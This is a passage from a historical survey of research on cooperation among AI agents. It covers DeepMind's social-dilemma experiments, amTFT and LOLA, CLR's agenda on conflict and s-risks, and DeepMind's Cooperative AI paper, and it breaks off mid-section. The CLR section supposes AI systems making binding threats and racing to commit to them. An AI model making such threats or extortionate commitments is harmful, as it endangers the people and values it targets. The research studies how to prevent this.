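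DeepMind's researchers trained populations of 30 agents and drew five for each episode. In Cleanup, populations of pure altruists collected 564 points on average. Most of these agents worked for the others while a few specialised in eating, so the points went to a small minority. Mixed populations with an average angle of 75° collected 1,939 points and shared them far more evenly.

McKee and colleagues concluded that diversity helps, but the populations in this comparison differ in average angle as well as diversity. They trained uniform and mixed populations with the same average only at 45°, where both collected almost nothing in Cleanup (1 and 6 points). In their version of Harvest, the pure altruists collected more than any mixed population, though again very unequally. The results are better evidence that a group can collect a high total while few of its members benefit.

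### Approximate Markov tit-for-tat

In tit-for-tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. A partner who understands this does best by cooperating. But the strategy needs moves labelled "cooperate" and "defect", which simulated worlds lack. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017), written at Facebook, introduced a substitute called approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT).

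They tested it in Coins, a game in which two players move around a five-by-five grid where coins in each player's colour appear. A player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Both do best if each takes only its own colour, and each averages zero if both grab everything.

The agent prepares and plays as follows:

1. Before the game, it trains a pair of cooperative policies, one for each player, by giving both players the sum of their rewards.
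2. It trains a second pair by giving each player only its own reward. In Coins, these policies grab every coin.
3. It starts the game with its cooperative policy. Whenever the partner departs from the cooperative policy, the agent simulates the game forward many times, once from the partner's actual move and once from the move that the policy would have chosen. The difference in the partner's average reward is what the partner gained by departing.
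4. It adds up these gains. When the total passes a threshold, it switches to the selfish policy for k steps, with k just long enough for the partner to lose more than it gained. Then it clears the account and cooperates again.

If mutual cooperation earns the partner 0.1 points a step and mutual defection earns nothing, a partner that gained 1 point by taking the wrong coin must face more than ten steps of punishment to end up worse off. In practice, the designer multiplies the gain by a factor above 1, which deters cheating more strongly but makes a mistaken accusation more harmful.

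Lerer and Peysakhovich compared amTFT with agents that always cooperated, agents that always defected, and a "Grim" agent that defected forever after any departure from its own cooperative policy. These are the scores in Coins:

| Strategy | Score against its own copy | Against a defector, gain or loss compared with defecting too | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
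| Always cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always defect | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Grim | 2 | 0 | −59 |
| amTFT | 63 | −16 | 33 |

Only amTFT made cooperation worthwhile for the partner. Grim did no better than a plain defector because Coins can be played cooperatively in many ways, and Grim treated any unfamiliar move as a defection. An amTFT agent ignores an unfamiliar move if the partner gains nothing by it.

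The researchers also paired fixed agents with a selfish agent that was still learning. The selfish agent learned to steal coins from an unconditional cooperator but learned to cooperate with amTFT, and this cooperation left both players better off.

### Learning with opponent-learning awareness

An amTFT agent responds to a partner within a single game. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, a method for influencing what the partner learns from one game to the next. The team developed it at OpenAI.

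Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the adjustable numbers that determine the two agents' policies, and let V₁ and V₂ be the total rewards that the agents can expect. An ordinary learner, which Foerster and colleagues call naive, changes θ₁ in the direction that raises V₁ and treats θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA agent expects the partner to take an ordinary learning step of its own, Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂, and tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its reward after that step. This gives the update

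θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂.

Here ∇₁ and ∇₂ are the rates of change with respect to θ₁ and θ₂, and δ and η are step sizes. The first added term, δ ∇₁V₁, is the ordinary learning step. In the last term, ∇₂V₁ measures how the partner's policy affects the agent's reward, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how the agent's policy affects the direction in which the partner learns. Their product moves the agent towards policies that lead the partner to learn behaviour that benefits the agent.

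The last term of LOLA's update has no effect in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. With the payoffs in DeepMind's table, the partner gains one point by defecting whatever the agent does, so the agent cannot change the direction in which the partner learns (∇₁∇₂V₂ = 0). A LOLA agent therefore learns to defect like any other. In the repeated game, a policy can depend on the previous round. An agent that becomes more likely to return cooperation increases its partner's payoff from cooperating, and the last term moves the agent's policy in that direction.

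Foerster and colleagues gave each agent five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the round before. With their payoffs, steady cooperation earns −1 a round and steady defection −2. In one set of experiments, the row agent's average reward was:

| | Partner is naive | Partner uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent is naive** | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| **Agent uses LOLA** | −1.28 | −1.04 |

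An agent earned more with LOLA whichever method its partner used. Two LOLA agents usually learned a strategy close to tit-for-tat. The researchers also tried an agent that expected its partner to use LOLA and adjusted for that, but against a LOLA agent it earned no more than plain LOLA did.

They then trained neural-network policies on Lerer and Peysakhovich's Coins, which they called the Coin Game. Naive learners picked up coins of either colour, while about 80 per cent of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour. Taking a coin of one's own colour adds 1 point to the joint total and taking the other player's subtracts 1, so 80 per cent yields 0.6 points per coin out of a possible 1.

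These agents could read the exact parameters of each other's networks, which a rival would be unlikely to allow. When they had to estimate each other's policies from behaviour, the share fell to about 60 per cent, or 0.2 points per coin. LOLA's success in the simple repeated game therefore only partly carried over to a game in which agents had to move around.

### Learned reciprocity

Both methods had their successes in games for two. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, brought reciprocity to DeepMind's five-player games. They trained one selfish agent, the "innovator", alongside "imitators" that try to be as nice to others as the innovator is. The imitator's extra reward is

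−(N_imitator − N_innovator)²,

where each N is a measure of how nice the agent has recently been. This is formally another change to the reward, but what it rewards is a response to someone else's behaviour.

In one version, the researchers defined niceness by hand, for example as the amount of waste an agent had cleaned. In the other, a neural network learned to measure it by estimating how much each of the innovator's actions raised or lowered the imitator's future reward. The imitator applied the same estimates to its own actions. In Coins, the network gave clearly negative scores to taking the other player's coins and scores near zero to everything else.

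With four imitators in Cleanup, the innovator learned to go and clean the water periodically, and the imitators followed. The innovator had a selfish reason to clean, since the imitators would also have copied it if it had stayed idle. When the researchers replaced the imitators with copies of the innovator and continued training, the agents soon became more selfish and cleaned less.

In Coins, the imitators did better than selfish agents but fell far short of amTFT's almost perfect cooperation. Eccles and colleagues attributed this to amTFT's sharp switches between two policies, which make it easy for a partner to learn what triggers them. But amTFT needs a simulator of the game and is hard to apply when many agents must divide different jobs among themselves. Imitators learn as they play and can match intermediate degrees of cooperation.

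### One obvious way to cooperate

Lerer and Peysakhovich defined cooperation as maximising the sum of the players' rewards. They assumed that any two cooperative policies are compatible and that all cooperative policies divide the gains in the same way. Without this assumption, they wrote, the players also have to agree on how to cooperate and how to split the gains, a problem they left to future research. The assumption is harmless in Coins because the game is symmetric and each player can stick to coins of its own colour.

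Learned reciprocity depends on symmetry even more directly. The imitator scores its own actions with a network trained on the innovator's, so both agents need the same possible actions and the same payoffs. Inequity-averse agents treat equal rewards as the standard, which is much less clearly right when some have worked harder or need more. LOLA's update rule includes no measure of fairness, but the researchers tested whether it produced cooperation in games where one cooperative outcome stood out.

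Even Cleanup does not quite fit the assumption, because some agents must clean while others eat, and every agent would rather eat. In Hughes and colleagues' experiment, two of the five guilty agents did the cleaning. Chance in training determined which two, but all five had the same designer. Separately designed agents might each expect the others to clean. In 2021, researchers from DeepMind and CLR showed that such methods can fail badly when agents disagree about what is fair.

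### Who could adopt these methods

Some of the methods work only if one designer controls most or all of the agents:

| Method | What the agent needs | Who used it in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | everyone's rewards | all five agents |
| Envy | everyone's rewards | as few as one in five |
| Social influence | others' policies, or a model that predicts their actions | one or more agents |
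| Social value orientation | everyone's rewards | the whole population |
| amTFT | a simulator and the partner's rewards | one agent was enough |
| LOLA | the partner's policy or an estimate of it, and a partner that is still learning | one agent was enough |
| Learned reciprocity | the partner's observations and actions | one agent in two, or four in five |

The researchers showed only for amTFT and LOLA that a self-interested party would gain by adopting the method alone. Hughes and colleagues judged the outcome by the group's results. One envious agent could protect the harvest for everybody, but it lost some of its own reward each time it fined another agent. A company that deployed a guilty agent among selfish ones would give up reward so that its rivals could collect more apples.

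*Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) and *LOQA* (2024) develop the idea behind LOLA further, and *LOQA* applies it to partners that learn by Q-learning. The SocialJax suite (2025) applies Hughes and colleagues' conditions for many-player dilemmas to its worlds.

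## 2019 to 2020: the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda on conflict

Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) worried about failures of cooperation that nobody could undo, unlike those in DeepMind's simulations, which restarted after each episode. In December 2019 they began publishing their agenda on conflict as a series of forum posts. In the preface, CLR explained why an organisation devoted to reducing suffering would study bargaining and war.

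In the agenda, CLR defined s-risks as risks of "cosmically significant" amounts of suffering, meaning significant relative to the future suffering that people can expect and might influence. Such suffering could arise from malevolence, accidents or conflict. CLR considered s-risks from conflict among the most important, tractable and neglected. In particular, it thought strategic threats against altruistic values might be among the largest sources of expected suffering (suffering weighted by its probability).

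A threatener looks for whatever its target most wants to prevent. If the target is an AI system acting for people who care about the suffering of others, threatening to cause suffering gives the threatener leverage, even if the threatener is indifferent to suffering. If the target refuses, the threatener may carry out the threat. Clifton distinguished threats against an AI system's own resources from threats against what its human overseers ultimately value, and thought the second kind might be much worse.

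Rohin Shah, who ran the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, partly agreed in a comment on the preface. Conflict and threats seemed to him the most plausible route to s-risks, because an AI that is indifferent to people has no particular reason to make them suffer instead of letting them die out. But he expected other technical safety work to do more good unless s-risks matter far more than extinction, because an indifferent AI seemed both more likely and easier to address.

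Another reader objected that s-risks need not involve threats. The preface originally compared s-risks with all suffering on Earth so far. By that standard, an intergalactic civilisation could cause an s-risk by spending 0.01 per cent of its resources on simulations that contain suffering, such as simulations of nature. Shah replied that he had meant the biggest s-risks, in which something deliberately optimises for suffering.

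CLR scheduled the first main instalment of the agenda for 15 December 2019 and published the complete document in January 2020. Clifton introduced it on the Effective Altruism Forum as the agenda of the Effective Altruism Foundation, CLR's parent organisation, but the Alignment Forum copy now carries CLR's name.

### What AI might change

CLR hoped that the agenda would also interest people who did not share its focus on suffering, and Clifton described the problem more broadly as catastrophic failures of cooperation. More capable parties can destroy more when bargaining fails. Clifton also expected AI to change how parties deal with one another in three ways:

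- **Commitment.** AI systems may be able to make promises and threats that others have more reason to believe.
- **Self-modification.** A system may be able to rewrite itself or build a successor, and so change what it will want to do later.
- **Modelling others.** A system may be able to predict another system in detail, perhaps by reading its code.

These changes could make cooperation easier or harder. A system that can show others its code could prove that it will keep a promise, which people find hard to do. But AI systems lack some of the signals that people have evolved, such as visible anger, and a system whose workings nobody understands may struggle to convince others of its intentions. Clifton thought that people using narrow but powerful AI tools could get into the same conflicts as autonomous agents.

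### Why rational parties fight

Clifton turned to political science for a theory of conflict. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states fight when war is costly. Whatever the outcome of a war, both sides would have been better off agreeing to it in advance and saving the cost of fighting. A rational explanation must therefore show why the two sides could not find a bargain that both preferred, not just that a state expects to gain from war.

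Suppose that states A and B claim a territory worth 100 to each of them. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would cost each side 20. On average, war gives

- A: 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40
- B: 0.4 × 100 − 20 = 20.

Both states therefore prefer any division that gives A more than 40 and less than 80. The range of acceptable bargains is 40 wide, which is the combined cost of the war. Fearon proved that such a range exists whenever the states can divide the stakes finely, agree on the odds and do not enjoy gambling for its own sake. He then gave three reasons why rational states might still fight:

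- **Private information.** Each side knows things about its own strength or resolve that the other does not, and has reasons to misrepresent them.
- **Commitment problems.** A bargain exists that both sides prefer to war, but at least one side would later have a reason to break it.
- **Indivisible stakes.** The sides cannot divide what they are fighting over, such as a throne.

#### Indivisible stakes and the simulated war

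Fearon found indivisible stakes the least convincing of these explanations. States can usually compensate each other with money or concessions on other issues, or they could take turns or draw lots. He noted that Mafia bosses had apparently avoided wars between families by using lotteries to share out construction contracts.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, added that war over something indivisible is itself a lottery, but a destructive one. Both sides would do better with a lottery that had the same odds without the fighting. In the example, a draw that awards the territory to A with probability 0.6 is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, so each gains 20 compared with fighting. In Clifton's version, the two countries run a war simulator they both trust once and award the territory to the winner.

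After the draw, the loser has nothing but could still go to war and expect 40 if it is A or 20 if it is B. It therefore has a reason to ignore the result, even though both states wanted the draw beforehand. Powell compared this with arbitration in a contract dispute, which achieves little if the losing party can still go to court. He concluded that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem. If the states could instead split the territory 60–40, neither would gain by fighting afterwards, so the agreement would hold without outside enforcement as long as the odds stayed the same.

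#### When power shifts

Powell showed that a large, rapid shift in power can cause a war even when both sides know everything relevant. For example, suppose A and B are dividing an income of 100 this year and another 100 next year. The winner of a war this year takes both years' income, and war again costs each side 20. A would win a war with probability 0.8 this year but only 0.1 next year.

If they fight now, A can expect 0.8 × 200 − 20 = 140 and B can expect 0.2 × 200 − 20 = 20. Both would prefer a peaceful division of 160 for A and 40 for B. But B has only this year's 100 to give now, so A would have to wait until next year for the other 60. By then, B could expect 0.9 × 100 − 20 = 70 from fighting and would leave A at most 30. Because A can count on no more than 130 from peace, it attacks this year.

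A smaller shift would not lead to war. If A's chance of winning next year were 0.3, B could expect only 50 from fighting then, so it could credibly leave A up to 50. A could get up to 150 without a war, which is more than the 140 it expects from attacking. Powell was writing about states, but a sudden jump in one side's AI capabilities could create the same problem as a sudden jump in military strength.

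#### When both sides expect to win

In the earlier example of a single territory worth 100, if each state believes it would win with probability 0.75, each expects 0.75 × 100 − 20 = 55 from war and will accept nothing less. Together they demand 110 out of 100, so no division satisfies both.

The two states cannot both be right about the odds. Fearon, following the economist John Harsanyi, argued that fully rational parties with the same information would make the same estimate, so each state must know something that the other does not. They could in theory share what they know. But a weak state gains by pretending to be strong, so a strong state cannot prove its strength just by announcing it.

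A trusted simulator could help here too. Each state would expect 75 from a binding draw and 55 from war, so both would agree to the draw before seeing the simulator's estimate of the odds. But the simulator would need accurate information about both armies, and the states would have reasons to give it false information.

More destructive wars can make this sort of disagreement easier to settle. If war cost each state 30, each would demand only 45, and they could agree. Clifton cited a more general result by the political scientists Fey and Ramsay. In their model of bargaining between states with private information about their strength, a settlement that always avoids war exists only if war is costly enough. Fey and Ramsay assume that both sides know what war would cost each of them and start from the same beliefs about how strong each might be. Clifton doubted that parties could always agree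 on such things, and noted that trying to do so might lead to further bargaining problems.

Powell thought political scientists had relied too much on private information to explain war. After a few years of war, both sides should have a good idea of each other's strength, yet many wars continue. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. Commitment problems could help explain these long wars. Clifton also cited Kai Quek's experiments, in which people playing a war game fought much more often when they could not make enforceable commitments. Clifton considered commitment problems and private information the most plausible explanations of war between rational parties and organised much of the agenda around them.

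### Threats and commitment races

Wars can start because the parties are unable to make commitments, but commitments can also help extortionists. In an example that uses Clifton's payoffs, a threatener demands something from a target. If the target gives in, it loses 5 and the threatener gains 5. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2.

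Once the target has refused, carrying out the threat only lowers the threatener's payoff by another 2. A rational threatener would back down, and a target that knows this will refuse, so the threat should achieve nothing in a single encounter between rational parties. Game theorists capture this with subgame perfect equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium in which every later decision must also be rational when it is made.

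Threateners can become credible in other ways. They may build a reputation by carrying out threats against earlier targets. They may also be willing to punish others even when this leaves them worse off. People show this willingness in the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes how to divide some money and the other, who can accept or leave both with nothing, often rejects an unfair offer. Finally, a threatener may remove its own option of backing down, which self-modifying software might be able to do very reliably.

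If the threatener has bound itself in this way, the target gives in, because it would rather lose 5 than 10. But if the target has already bound itself to refuse, and the threatener knows this, the threatener has nothing to gain from a threat. Each side therefore wants to commit first. If both commit before either learns of the other's commitment, the threatener carries out the threat and both lose.

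#### The steering wheels

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) examined this problem for agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions. Such an agent does not care whether someone's past malice created the options it now faces. In a game of Chicken, if it sees the other driver throw the steering wheel out of the window, it swerves, because crashing would be worse than giving in to an unfair move. The other driver therefore benefits from throwing out the wheel first.

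In the agenda, Clifton took up the idea and warned that AI systems or their overseers might rush to commit to threats. In Clifton's version of Chicken, both drivers get 0 if they both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If they crash, each gets −10. In this game 2R equals T + S, so the condition 2R > T + S is not met, but that does not affect the incentive to commit first.

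The numbers do show, however, that a worse crash is not enough to explain the fear. Let K be the cost of a crash, with K greater than 1, and let q be the probability that the other driver drives on. Then the average payoffs are

- swerving: −q
- driving on: (1 − q) − Kq.

A driver is willing to randomise only if these are equal, which gives q = 1/K. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver drives on with probability 1/K, and they crash with probability 1/K². Each driver's average loss from crashes is K × 1/K² = 1/K, which falls as crashes become more destructive.

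This assumes that the drivers know K and adjust their behaviour to it. Suppose instead that each commits to driving on with a fixed probability of 10 per cent, whatever a crash costs:

| Cost of a crash (K) | Chance of a crash in the mixed equilibrium | Average crash loss in the mixed equilibrium | Average crash loss with a fixed 10% chance of committing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
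| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 10 |

The case for worrying about commitment races therefore depends on agents making incompatible commitments and failing to become more careful as the stakes rise. This could happen if they commit before they understand the stakes, or if each wrongly assumes that the other can still give way. A rush to commit first makes both mistakes more likely, since an agent that waits to learn more may let the other commit first. We cannot infer from the Chicken table how often real AI systems would make these mistakes.

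Clifton left open when transparency would slow a commitment race and when it would encourage one. A country that watches its rival closely may detect a doomsday device before the rival finishes building it. But a driver in a game of chicken has more reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver can see it happen.

#### More careful commitments

Clifton suggested that agents could make less dangerous commitments. An agent could threaten to attack unless the other side accepts a particular split of the prize, rather than demanding all of it. To find a split, both agents estimate what they would get on average from the original game of Chicken, for example in its mixed equilibrium. They then use a bargaining rule to choose among the splits that would give both of them more than this. If they choose the same split, both receive their shares and neither carries out a threat.

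However, the agents may use different rules. If one agent's rule gives it 60 per cent of the prize and the other's gives each of them half, their demands total 110 per cent, and both carry out their threats even though each considered its own demand fair. Slightly different estimates of the payoffs could have the same effect. Clifton acknowledged that the scheme was brittle, and suggested that agents might instead commit to a bargaining procedure, such as taking turns to make offers. The agenda also discusses surrogate goals, which are meant to divert threats towards something that the target does not truly value.

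### Program games

Being able to commit can also bring cooperation where rational players would otherwise defect. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program games, in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before it chooses a move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players can submit the following program:

1. Compare the other program's source code with your own.
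2. If they are identical, cooperate.
3. Otherwise, defect.

When both players submit this program, both cooperate and get −1 in the table with prison sentences. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets −2 at best. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair of programs is a Nash equilibrium of the program game. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium. The players cooperate in a single round, with no future rounds to punish a defector.

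Tennenholtz's program is too strict to be practical. If two programmers had the same idea but named a variable differently, their programs would defect against each other. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, so access to source code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

Clifton noted that most research on program games had dealt with two players and a single round, and wanted methods for finding cooperative programs in more general games. Real agents may also see only part of each other's code, and even full access may not be enough. In one of Clifton's examples, two robots play the Prisoner's Dilemma by pressing buttons. Each can read the other's program, but neither can be sure that the other will press the button its program selects. An agent may also lack the computing power to work out what a complicated program will do. Clifton suggested that cryptographic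 methods might help, such as zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it.

In the agenda, Clifton also considers whether similar agents could cooperate without reading each other's code. The example comes from Douglas Hofstadter, who imagined sending the same letter to 20 people chosen for their rationality. They can answer C, which gives each of the others $2, or D, which gives themselves $5. Each person gets $5 more by answering D, whatever the others do, but everyone gets $38 if all answer C and only $5 if all answer D.

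Someone who expects the others to reason the same way might treat their own answer of C as evidence that the others will answer C too. Under standard causal decision theory, this argument fails because one person's answer cannot cause anyone else's. Clifton gave a section of the agenda to the argument and related problems, but acknowledged that researchers still needed to say exactly what makes two agents similar in the relevant sense.

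### A framework for learning agents

Clifton then returned to the kind of agents that DeepMind trained. The agenda sketches a general method for two agents whose designers can simulate the game in advance and bargain over the policies to use:

1. The two sides agree on a welfare function, a rule that scores joint outcomes.
2. They find the pair of policies with the highest score, and both agents start by following these policies.
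3. Each agent watches for signs that the other has departed from its policy.
4. If an agent detects a departure, it switches to a policy that punishes the other.

The approximate Markov tit-for-tat method fits this description, with the sum of the two players' rewards as its welfare function. Clifton pointed out that other methods of this kind had also used the sum implicitly, and listed several alternatives from bargaining theory.

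Here V₁ and V₂ are the two agents' expected long-term payoffs from a pair of policies. The disagreement point, d₁ and d₂, gives their expected payoffs if they do not cooperate. Suppose d₁ = d₂ = 0 and the agents can choose between three pairs of policies: X gives them 20 and 5, Y gives 14 and 10, and Z gives 11 each. They can also choose between these pairs at random.

| Welfare function | Rule | Choice in the example |
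|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | maximise V₁ + V₂ | X: 20 and 5 |
| Nash | maximise (V₁ − d₁)(V₂ − d₂) | Y: 14 and 10 |
| Egalitarian | maximise the smaller of V₁ − d₁ and V₂ − d₂ | Z: 11 and 11 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | give both agents the same fraction of their largest possible gain, and make that fraction as large as possible | X with probability 28% and Y with probability 72%: about 15.7 and 8.6 on average |

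The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each agent about 78 per cent of the most it could gain, which is 20 for one and 11 for the other. All four choices are Pareto-optimal, but they divide the gains between the agents quite differently.

Each rule has properties that might recommend it. The Nash rule's choice does not depend on the units in which each agent measures its payoff, but the utilitarian rule's choice does. If the second agent counted every point as two, the sums for X, Y and Z would be 30, 34 and 33, and the utilitarian choice would change from X to Y even though the outcomes themselves were the same. The Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules ensure that extra resources never leave either agent worse off. Agents may therefore disagree over which rule to use even if both want to cooperate, and the joint paper in 2021 was about this disagreement.

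#### Detecting and punishing

How an agent detects a departure from the agreed policy depends on what it can observe. If it sees all the other agent's actions, it can compare them with that policy. If it sees only its own rewards, it can switch policies when its average reward falls too far below what cooperation should bring. It could also train a model to estimate the probability that the other agent is still cooperating.

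The harshest punishment for departing from cooperation is to keep the other agent's payoff as low as possible from then on. Two agents that threaten this are in a Nash equilibrium if both see everything. But Clifton called the strategy intuitively extremely dangerous, and noted that unforgiving strategies do badly in studies of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. If each agent had a 1 per cent chance per step of wrongly detecting a departure, cooperation would last only about 50 steps on average before one of them began a permanent punishment. Clifton suggested training more forgiving punishment policies, similar to tit-for-tat, and choosing between them at random to make them harder to exploit.

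### What the agenda took from DeepMind's work

Researchers could already test some of these ideas in environments from the DeepMind programme. In the agenda, Clifton recommends Leibo and colleagues' sequential social dilemmas for this purpose and cites the 2017 commons model as an example of overuse of a shared resource. Clifton expected advanced AI systems to differ a good deal from those of the time, but thought that some features of deep learning might persist and that experiments could be useful preparation for later work in any case.

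Clifton also wrote that many of the failures that concerned CLR "can be understood as mutual defection in a social dilemma". This describes an arms race well. It also fits a commitment race if making a threat counts as defecting and holding back counts as cooperating. It fits the basic threat game less well, because only one of the two parties can make the threat. It also does not cover two agents that both want a fair outcome but use different bargaining rules.

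Clifton found no approach to cooperation between deep reinforcement learning agents that was general, scalable and theoretically principled. The methods behind the agenda's framework assumed two players, neither with private information about its aims. DeepMind had trained larger groups, but mostly by changing the agents' rewards, a change that separate owners might have no reason to accept. Some methods, including the main version of LOLA, also assumed that agents could see much of each other's inner workings, and Clifton asked how agents could verify such information in practice.

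In the agenda, Clifton also asked whether agents trained together would learn to punish unfair behaviour even when this left them worse off, as people often do. DeepMind's envious agents already punished others in this way, but Hughes and colleagues had built the motive into their rewards. If such a motive emerged unintentionally, agents might reject peaceful bargains that a purely rational agent would accept. Clifton also asked whether ordinary adversarial training, which searches for situations where a system behaves badly, would reveal a tendency to make destructive threats, or whether researchers would need special methods to find it.

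### Research that could make threats more effective

Clifton warned that the agenda's own research might do harm, because a better understanding of credible commitment could make threats more effective and more common. In program games, for example, one program might cooperate only with an exact copy of itself, while another might carry out a threat unless its target pays. Both are conditional commitments that others can check, so a technique that lets an agent prove it is running the cooperative program could also let an extortionist prove it is running the threatening one.

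Simplified models of rationality could also do harm. Clifton referred to arguments that some Cold War strategists had made matters worse by applying such models naively. An adviser who relied on the single-encounter threat game might tell a target to refuse every demand because no rational threatener would follow through. That advice would be disastrous if the threatener had already committed itself to following through, or if it was willing to punish the target even when doing so hurt itself.

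The agenda therefore includes research on the risks of the research itself. Clifton proposed studying how earlier formal work had influenced real decisions, and examining cases such as nuclear deterrence, ransomware, hostage-taking and extortion rackets. Societies may also have found ways to allow useful commitments while restricting harmful ones. For example, courts enforce contracts, which makes trade easier, but the law does not usually let people arrange to be locked up if they fail to carry out a threat. Clifton asked how much outcomes for society would change if people could make credible commitments of any kind.

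## 2020 to 2021: DeepMind's case for Cooperative AI

CLR wrote its agenda mainly for readers who already worried about advanced AI, while DeepMind's researchers addressed AI researchers in general in December 2020. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) observed that much AI research had tried to make individual agents more intelligent, and proposed a new field to study how groups solve problems together. Allan Dafoe worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. His seven co-authors worked at DeepMind and included Leibo, Hughes and McKee, who had led the work on Gathering, guilty agents and social value orientation.

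They prepared the paper for a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The first draft dates from August 2019, four months before CLR began publishing its agenda, so the paper did not begin as a reply to CLR.

### What the field includes

Dafoe and colleagues defined Cooperative AI as AI research that tries to help individuals, human and machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. They wanted a precise definition because they feared the term would otherwise be confused with "trustworthy" or "beneficial" AI.

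The definition leaves out most work on AI alignment, which is about getting an AI system to do what its users or designers intend. Suppose two companies each send a software agent to negotiate a contract. Getting each agent to pursue its own company's interests is a "vertical" problem in the paper's terms, because the company has authority over the agent. Getting the two agents to find a contract that benefits both companies is a "horizontal" problem. This problem can remain even if both agents are perfectly loyal, because they may bluff and fail to reach a good deal.

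In this scheme, Cooperative AI takes the agents' basic preferences as given. Some of DeepMind's earlier methods do not fit this assumption well, because they gave agents guilt and envy, which change what the agents want.

### Where cooperation is possible

Dafoe and colleagues sorted opportunities to cooperate by how far the agents' interests overlap. At one extreme, whatever benefits one agent benefits the others. At the other, one agent's gain is always the other's loss, and cooperation is impossible. Mixed-motive situations lie between the two.

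Pure conflict is rare among possible games. If two players each have two choices and rank the four outcomes from best to worst, there are 144 distinct games, and the great majority contain some common interest. Adding a third player usually creates more common interest, since two of the three can gain by working together against the other. The count does not measure how often each game occurs in real life, but Dafoe and colleagues believed that pure conflict is rare there too.

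Yet the best-known successes of multi-agent AI were in chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft, all games of pure conflict. Dafoe and colleagues used keywords to classify the multi-agent papers that researchers in different fields cited. In machine learning and reinforcement learning, about 10 to 15 per cent of these citations were to papers on pure conflict, compared with 2 per cent in economics and 4 per cent in other multi-agent research. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledged that keywords are a rough guide. They suggested that two-player games of pure conflict had attracted so much work because such games are unusually easy to solve.

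Opportunities also differ by who is cooperating. Self-driving cars that performed well among other autonomous cars have struggled with human drivers, who assert themselves by inching forward at intersections. A researcher can also take the perspective of an individual who wants to do well among others, or of a planner who wants the whole group to do well. Of the earlier methods, LOLA suits the individual's perspective and guilt suits the planner's.

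### Four capabilities

Most of the paper covers four things that agents may need in order to cooperate. Dafoe and colleagues illustrated them with self-driving cars, a problem that engineers would soon face, and with pandemics, which show how much can depend on cooperation. COVID-19 had killed millions of people, and estimates of its economic damage ran to tens of trillions of dollars.

| Capability | Self-driving cars | Pandemic preparedness |
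|---|---|---|
| Understanding | A car judges whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed it | Countries learn enough about each other's risks and means to agree on fair contributions |
| Communication | A car warns the cars behind it of debris on the road | A government reports an outbreak reliably |
| Commitment | A car that wants to cross several lanes promises not to stay in the lane of the car that lets it in | Countries keep their promises to share supplies in a crisis |
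| Institutions | A city sets congestion charges | Countries build bodies to coordinate their responses |

#### Understanding

A simple game shows how ignorance alone can prevent cooperation. Two researchers, a row player and a column player, must each choose problem C or problem D. The column player prefers C whatever the row player does. The row player wants both to choose the same problem and doesn't mind which.

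| | Column works on C | Column works on D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row works on C** | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| **Row works on D** | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

The only Nash equilibrium is for both to work on C, which is also the best outcome for both. But suppose the row player does not know what the column player prefers, and believes the column player will choose C with probability q. Then C earns the row player q − 0.1(1 − q) on average, and D earns 1 − q. If q is below about 52 per cent, the row player chooses D. If the column player then chooses C, the row player gets 0 and the column player gets 0.5, when each could have had 1.

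More understanding can also make cooperation harder. If two players know that they will play the Prisoner's Dilemma exactly ten times, each has a reason to defect in the tenth round, because the other can no longer retaliate. Expecting this, each has a reason to defect in the ninth round, and so on back to the first. Players who don't follow the reasoning that far, or doubt that the other does, may keep cooperating.

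#### Communication

In Stag Hunt, each player must know the payoffs and also trust the other to cooperate. In the paper's version, two hunters who catch the stag together get 1 each, a hunter who pursues it alone gets −1.2, and a hunter who goes for a hare gets 0. If one says "stag" and the other believes it, both do best by hunting the stag.

Saying "stag" is good evidence of cooperation here partly because of the payoffs. A hunter who plans to catch a hare gets 0 whatever the other does, so he has nothing to gain by lying. In DeepMind's 2017 table for Stag Hunt, however, a defector gets 3 if the other cooperates and only 1 if the other defects. A hunter who planned to defect would also say "stag", so the word would be weaker evidence of cooperation.

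Talk is even less useful in Chicken. Each driver wants the other to believe it will drive straight on, so each may say it will, and may ignore the other or pretend not to hear. Dafoe and colleagues suggested that agents could rely on signals they would lose too much by faking, or on a trusted mediator.

#### Commitment

Dafoe and colleagues cited Fearon and Powell, as Clifton had, to explain why agents that understand each other may still fail to cooperate. They mentioned indivisible stakes in a footnote.

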